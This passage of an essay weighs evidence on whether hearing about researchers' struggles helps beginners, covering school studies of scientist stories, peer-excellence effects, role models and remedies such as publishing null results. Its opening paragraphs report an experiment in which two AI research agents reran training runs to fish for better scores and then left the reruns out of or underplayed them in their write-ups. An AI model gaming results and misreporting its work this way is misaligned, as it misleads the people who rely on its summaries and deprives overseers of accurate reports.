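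When they struggled to make progress, both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. They acknowledged in their transcripts that this would falsely inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol didn't mention them in its write-up at all. In the write-ups, both agents also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye concluded that although the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", they left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

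The experiment covered one research task, and Owen and Bye say it's unclear whether the agents were cheating, confused or just incoherent. But they could identify the reruns because they had the transcripts as well as the write-ups, whereas a peer reviewer normally has only the paper. Beginners who hand experiments to an agent can read its logs and count the runs before they believe its summary.

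### What the remedies cost

Publishing more negative results would address the problem Franco and colleagues found, which is that researchers decide not to write them up. Other people could avoid repeating the work, and a later study that succeeded by luck wouldn't be the only one on record. But a write-up takes time that researchers could spend on something more likely to help their careers. Franco and colleagues suggest prestigious outlets for null results, and penalties from funders for people who never write up funded studies. Penalties seem reasonable for an expensive national survey but absurd for a two-day mini-project. Readers also have to judge how competent the work was. The TESS null results are worth reading largely because reviewers had already checked the designs.

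Process records show the steps that papers leave out, so they are the most direct way to show a beginner what somebody else's confused week looked like. Researchers have to keep notes and be willing to publish their mistakes. Few readers would want the whole record, and nobody would read the logs of 4,789 jobs, so a record works better beside a paper than inside it. Companies have another reason to keep their records private. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works can skip much of the experimentation and reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.

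Morrison and colleagues propose something much easier, mainly so that outsiders can judge environmental impact. They ask developers to report, at a minimum, the ratio of resources used in development to those used in the final training runs. For Olmo 3, that ratio is about 4.6 in GPU-hours. Authors could add this figure in one line, and readers would learn how much computing the paper leaves out, but not what went wrong.

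Registered reports do the most to prevent selective reporting, because the journal commits to publishing before anyone knows the result. But researchers need a precise hypothesis and a settled plan, and they have to wait for reviewers before they begin. Nanda could not have registered his main idea about Othello-GPT in advance, because he didn't have it for most of the project. Waiting weeks for approval of each experiment would also make little sense when experiments take minutes. The format is better suited to a slow, decisive test near the end of a project. Even then, readers would learn no more than they do now about how the researchers came up with their hypothesis, because the report would start with it already finished.

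## Whether hearing about struggle helps beginners

Nobody appears to have tested whether Nanda's advice helps the people who read it. A mentoring programme could test this fairly simply by giving his posts to half its newcomers and something equally long about technique to the rest, then checking who was still doing research a year later. The evidence so far is all indirect and comes from school pupils, online students and established scientists.

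Nanda is addressing impostor feelings, the belief that one is less able than others think and will be found out. *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome* (Bravata et al., 2020) reviewed 62 studies and found rates from 9% to 82%, depending largely on the questionnaire and the cutoff. Nanda can reasonably say the feeling is common, but these rates vary too much to show how common it is. The review found no study that had tested a treatment.

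Gin and colleagues (2021) interviewed 50 life-sciences PhD students with depression for *PhDepression*. The students more often described research as making their depression worse, and teaching as making it better. They commonly mentioned failure and a lack of structure, both of which Nanda tells people to expect while exploring. Because all of the students had depression, the interviews can't show how common these reactions are among PhD students in general. There seems to be no comparable study of people entering AI safety.

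### Stories about struggling scientists

In the experiments closest to Nanda's advice, teenagers read stories about famous scientists. *Even Einstein Struggled* (Lin-Siegler, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) analysed results for 402 pupils, most from low-income families, at four US high schools. The stories were about 800 words long and covered Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday. Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned pupils to read about the scientists' intellectual struggles (such as failed experiments), their personal struggles (such as poverty), or their achievements, much as a textbook would describe them.

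The table shows the pupils' average science grades for the six weeks before and after the stories, in standard deviations above the class average.

| Stories | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual struggles | 0.04 | 0.12 | +0.08 |
| Personal struggles | 0.13 | 0.17 | +0.04 |
| Achievements | 0.22 | 0.08 | −0.14 |

After adjusting for earlier grades, Lin-Siegler and colleagues found that both struggle groups did significantly better than the achievement group. The effect was small. The type of story explained about 2% of the variation left after accounting for earlier grades. Most of the gap came from the fall in the achievement group's grades, and neither struggle group's rise was statistically significant. Teachers College, Columbia University still credited the struggle stories with significantly improving grades in its press release, *Learning About Struggles of Famous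 Scientists May Help Students Succeed in Science*. Because every pupil read some kind of story, the experiment can't show whether struggle stories helped or achievement stories did harm.

Only pupils with low grades benefited from the stories. The result may therefore not apply well to new researchers, since most of them were good students. They may feel like low performers once they start research, but nobody has checked whether the stories help people in that position.

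It is also unclear why the stories worked. Lin-Siegler and colleagues expected them to change pupils' beliefs about intelligence and effort and how they explained failure, but the stories had no detectable effect on any of the five measures of motivation. Stories about personal hardship helped as much as stories about failed experiments, which would be odd if the benefit came from a more accurate picture of science. In interviews, pupils in the two struggle groups felt connected to more of the three scientists (averages of 1.90 and 1.75) than pupils who read about achievements (1.41). Feeling that a scientist was like them may have mattered more than learning how often experiments fail.

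In an earlier experiment, Hong and Lin-Siegler randomly divided 271 low-achieving pupils at a Taiwanese school into three groups (*How Learning About Scientists' Struggles Influences Students' Interest and Learning in Physics*, 2012). All of them took the same online physics lessons. One group also read about the struggles of Galileo, Newton and Einstein, another read about their achievements, and the third read no stories.

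The struggle group averaged 1.93 points out of 14 on hard questions about how the scientists' theories were related, compared with 0.78 for the achievement group and 0.74 for the group with no stories. This is a large effect, though 1.93 is still a very low score. The three groups did about equally well on ordinary textbook problems. The struggle stories made the lessons more interesting only to pupils who had started with little interest in science.

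But the struggle stories also taught some physics. One described how Galileo saw large and small hailstones land together and came to doubt Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster, while the achievement version was a list of dated events. Pupils earned credit on the hard questions for explaining how one theory led to another, so the struggle group may have done better because it had read more relevant material. The achievement stories did no measurable harm to learning in this study, which makes the fall in grades in the later American study harder to interpret.

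The 2016 study was partly an attempt to replicate this one, and Xiaodong Lin-Siegler worked on both. Neither study followed the pupils for more than a few weeks. Slightly improving school grades is also very different from deciding whether to spend another month on a research project.

### When other people's success discourages

Beginners mostly see other people's work at its best, and there is better evidence that this can put people off. Rogers and Feller (2016), in *Discouraged by Peer Excellence*, studied 5,740 students on an online course who had each marked at least three classmates' essays. The course handed out the essays at random, so some students got much better ones than others. About 68% of those who marked essays of average quality earned a certificate, compared with 45% of the 100 students who marked the best essays.

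With 100 students, chance alone could easily move that 45% by ten points in either direction, but the gap is still large. It was this large only for students who marked the very best essays. Across the whole course, marking essays that were one standard deviation better lowered a student's chance of a certificate by only about one percentage point. Marking poor essays didn't make students any more likely to finish.

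Rogers and Feller then ran an online experiment with 361 people to find out why. Each participant wrote an essay and read either two excellent essays or two poor ones, supposedly by their peers. Of those who read the poor essays, 43% chose to write another essay for a possible bonus, compared with 27% of those who read the excellent ones. Those who read the excellent essays were also less confident that they could write as well, which helped explain statistically why fewer of them continued. The experiment had no neutral group, so the poor essays may also have encouraged people.

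Someone who learns a field by reading its best papers is in a similar position to those 100 students. The comparison isn't exact, because the students had reason to think they were seeing typical classmates' work, while a newcomer knows that most papers come from more experienced people. Rogers and Feller suggest that teachers show students a mixture of work or tell them when a piece is exceptional, though they didn't test either idea. Nanda does something like the second when he describes a paper as a "highlights reel".

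Whether a star inspires or discourages people seems to depend on whether they think they could do as well. Lockwood (1998), in *How Do People Respond to Role Models?*, summarises experiments that she and Ziva Kunda published the year before. A highly successful teacher inspired future teachers, but a successful accountant had no effect on them. A star in their own field raised people's opinion of themselves if they believed they could still achieve as much, but lowered it if they thought it was too late or that their abilities were fixed.

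Lockwood's own thesis experiments are the evidence that fits Nanda's advice least well. She had students read about someone in a different career who had overcome poor university grades. She expected the obstacle to make this person seem relevant despite the different career, and it did, especially for students with low self-esteem. But those students were less likely to believe they could be as successful, and they thought worse of themselves after reading, while students with high self-esteem thought better of themselves. She found the same pattern when White students read about a Black role model who had overcome discrimination.

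If people with impostor feelings react like the students with low self-esteem, a story of struggle could hurt the readers it is meant to comfort. But Lockwood also reports an experiment with Kunda that had the opposite result: when the star was a fellow student, students with low self-esteem felt better about themselves and those with high self-esteem felt worse. All of these experiments measured what people thought of themselves, and none tracked whether they gave up.

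Beginners may not see Nanda as someone they could match. He wandered a lot on the Othello project but still solved it within days, and a reader comforted by the wandering could easily lose that comfort on seeing how quickly he finished. An account by someone a year ahead might work better, but the evidence for that is thin. *Superstars Vs. Near Peers* (Ma and Balcetis, 2025), a conference poster covering four studies and 450 people, reported that superstar and near-peer mentors had different effects, but only at a weak level of statistical significance (*p* < 0.10).

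Successful people seem to lose little by admitting their failures. *Mitigating Malicious Envy* (Brooks, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports three online experiments and a field experiment at a competition where entrepreneurs pitched their companies. People felt less malicious envy, the kind that makes someone want to see a rival fail, when a successful person described failures as well as successes. The drop in envy wasn't due to the successful person losing status in their eyes.

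In the field experiment, Brooks and colleagues also found "suggestive evidence" of more benign envy, which makes people want to do as well themselves. According to *Brag Wisely*, Brooks's article about the research in Behavioral Scientist, admitting failures reduced malicious envy among Harvard undergraduates whether the high achiever was in the 99th percentile or the 87th. This is a good reason for senior researchers to be open about their failures, but feeling less malicious envy doesn't necessarily make anyone persist.

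### Why it might help

The economist Johannes Haushofer published *CV of Failures*, a list of the jobs, grants and awards he had failed to get. He explains that most of what he tries fails, but other people see only the successes, which makes them more likely to blame themselves for their own failures. Across five studies in *Hidden failures*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020) found that people shared their failures less than their successes, even when the failures contained more information.

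If Haushofer is right, knowing the normal failure rate should change what a beginner concludes from a bad fortnight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner thinks there is a 50% chance that they are suited to research, and then spends two weeks stuck. They believe that this happens to 20% of suitable beginners and 80% of unsuitable ones. By Bayes' rule, their chance of being suitable is now

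0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%.

If 70% of suitable beginners really do get stuck, the chance that a stuck beginner is suitable is about 47%. Being stuck was hardly evidence of unsuitability, and the beginner had been about to give up because of a wrong belief about how often other people get stuck.

A beginner who learns this may also blame a setback on the problem rather than on themselves, which gives them a reason to try something else. This is plausible and fits Nanda's view of being stuck as a skill issue. But Lin-Siegler and colleagues measured how pupils explained a failure, which the stories in the study didn't change. The evidence is better for a third explanation, that people keep going when they think they could do as well as the person they compare themselves with. Both the essay experiment and Lockwood's work support this, though neither involved researchers.

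Nanda's advice might work differently from a story because he tells readers outright that dead ends are normal, whereas the pupils had to work out for themselves what Curie's failed experiments meant for their own schoolwork. That directness could make his advice more effective than the stories, or easier to forget.

### When failure is a warning

Reassurance does harm when it leads people to ignore useful evidence. In the same invented example, suppose the beginner has worked with a good mentor for a year and has never finished even a small project. If this happens to 5% of suitable beginners and 30% of unsuitable ones, the chance that they are suitable falls from 50% to about 14%. A beginner who dismisses this as normal is making a bigger mistake than the one who panicked after two weeks. Nanda's pivot rules cover when to leave a project, but not when to leave research.

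People don't automatically learn from failure. Chicago Booth's *Either Analyze Your Mistakes or Repeat Them* describes an experiment in which participants answered questions with only two options, so being told "wrong" revealed the right answer as clearly as being told "right". Participants who were told they were wrong still scored lower on a later test of the same material. This supports Nanda's insistence on post-mortems, because a beginner who moves straight on to the next idea may not learn much from the last one.

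*The Exaggerated Benefits of Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler et al., 2024) found that people overestimate how often success follows failure, including how many professionals who fail a qualifying exam pass when they retake it. Someone who hears that every good researcher has failed a lot could easily make the same mistake. Most successful researchers may have hit many dead ends, but many people who never succeeded did too, so dead ends alone don't show whether someone will succeed.

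*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with those who narrowly won one. Only small differences in score separated the two groups, so they should have been very similar. Those who missed were more likely to disappear from the NIH system for good. But those who stayed went on to do better than the narrow winners, which looks at first like evidence that failure is good for people.

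Part of the advantage could come from weaker scientists leaving. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom produce a highly cited paper 20% of the time and half 10% of the time, so both groups average 15%. If 20 of the weaker scientists leave after missing the grant, the average for those who remain rises to 16.25%, though nobody has improved. Wang, Jones and Wang checked for this and concluded that it probably didn't explain the whole advantage, so the setback may have improved some of those who persevered.

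Even so, the comparison leaves out the people who quit, some of whom might have done well with the money. The applicants were also experienced enough to come close to winning a major grant. They learned from a near miss that their work was almost good enough, which is much more encouraging than anything a beginner learns from a failed mini-project. The study gives rejected applicants with strong proposals some reason to try again, but it doesn't show that beginners need more failures.

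A student who has been miserable for months may also put off getting help for depression if they have heard that everyone finds research frustrating. Nanda's advice to take breaks and set realistic standards is sensible for ordinary frustration, but Gin and colleagues interviewed people with depression. A mentor who tells a student that being stuck is normal should also ask how they are sleeping.

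### A different reason to be discouraged

Some beginners are discouraged for reasons unrelated to how they compare with other people. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

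The survey measured what people expected, and many of them may stay. But hearing that good mathematicians are often stuck does little to help a student who doubts there will be a job for them. They might believe Nanda's advice about confusion and dead ends and still reasonably decide to leave. To advise them well, a mentor would need to know which parts of the work people will still be doing in five years, and a researcher's past struggles are a poor guide to that.
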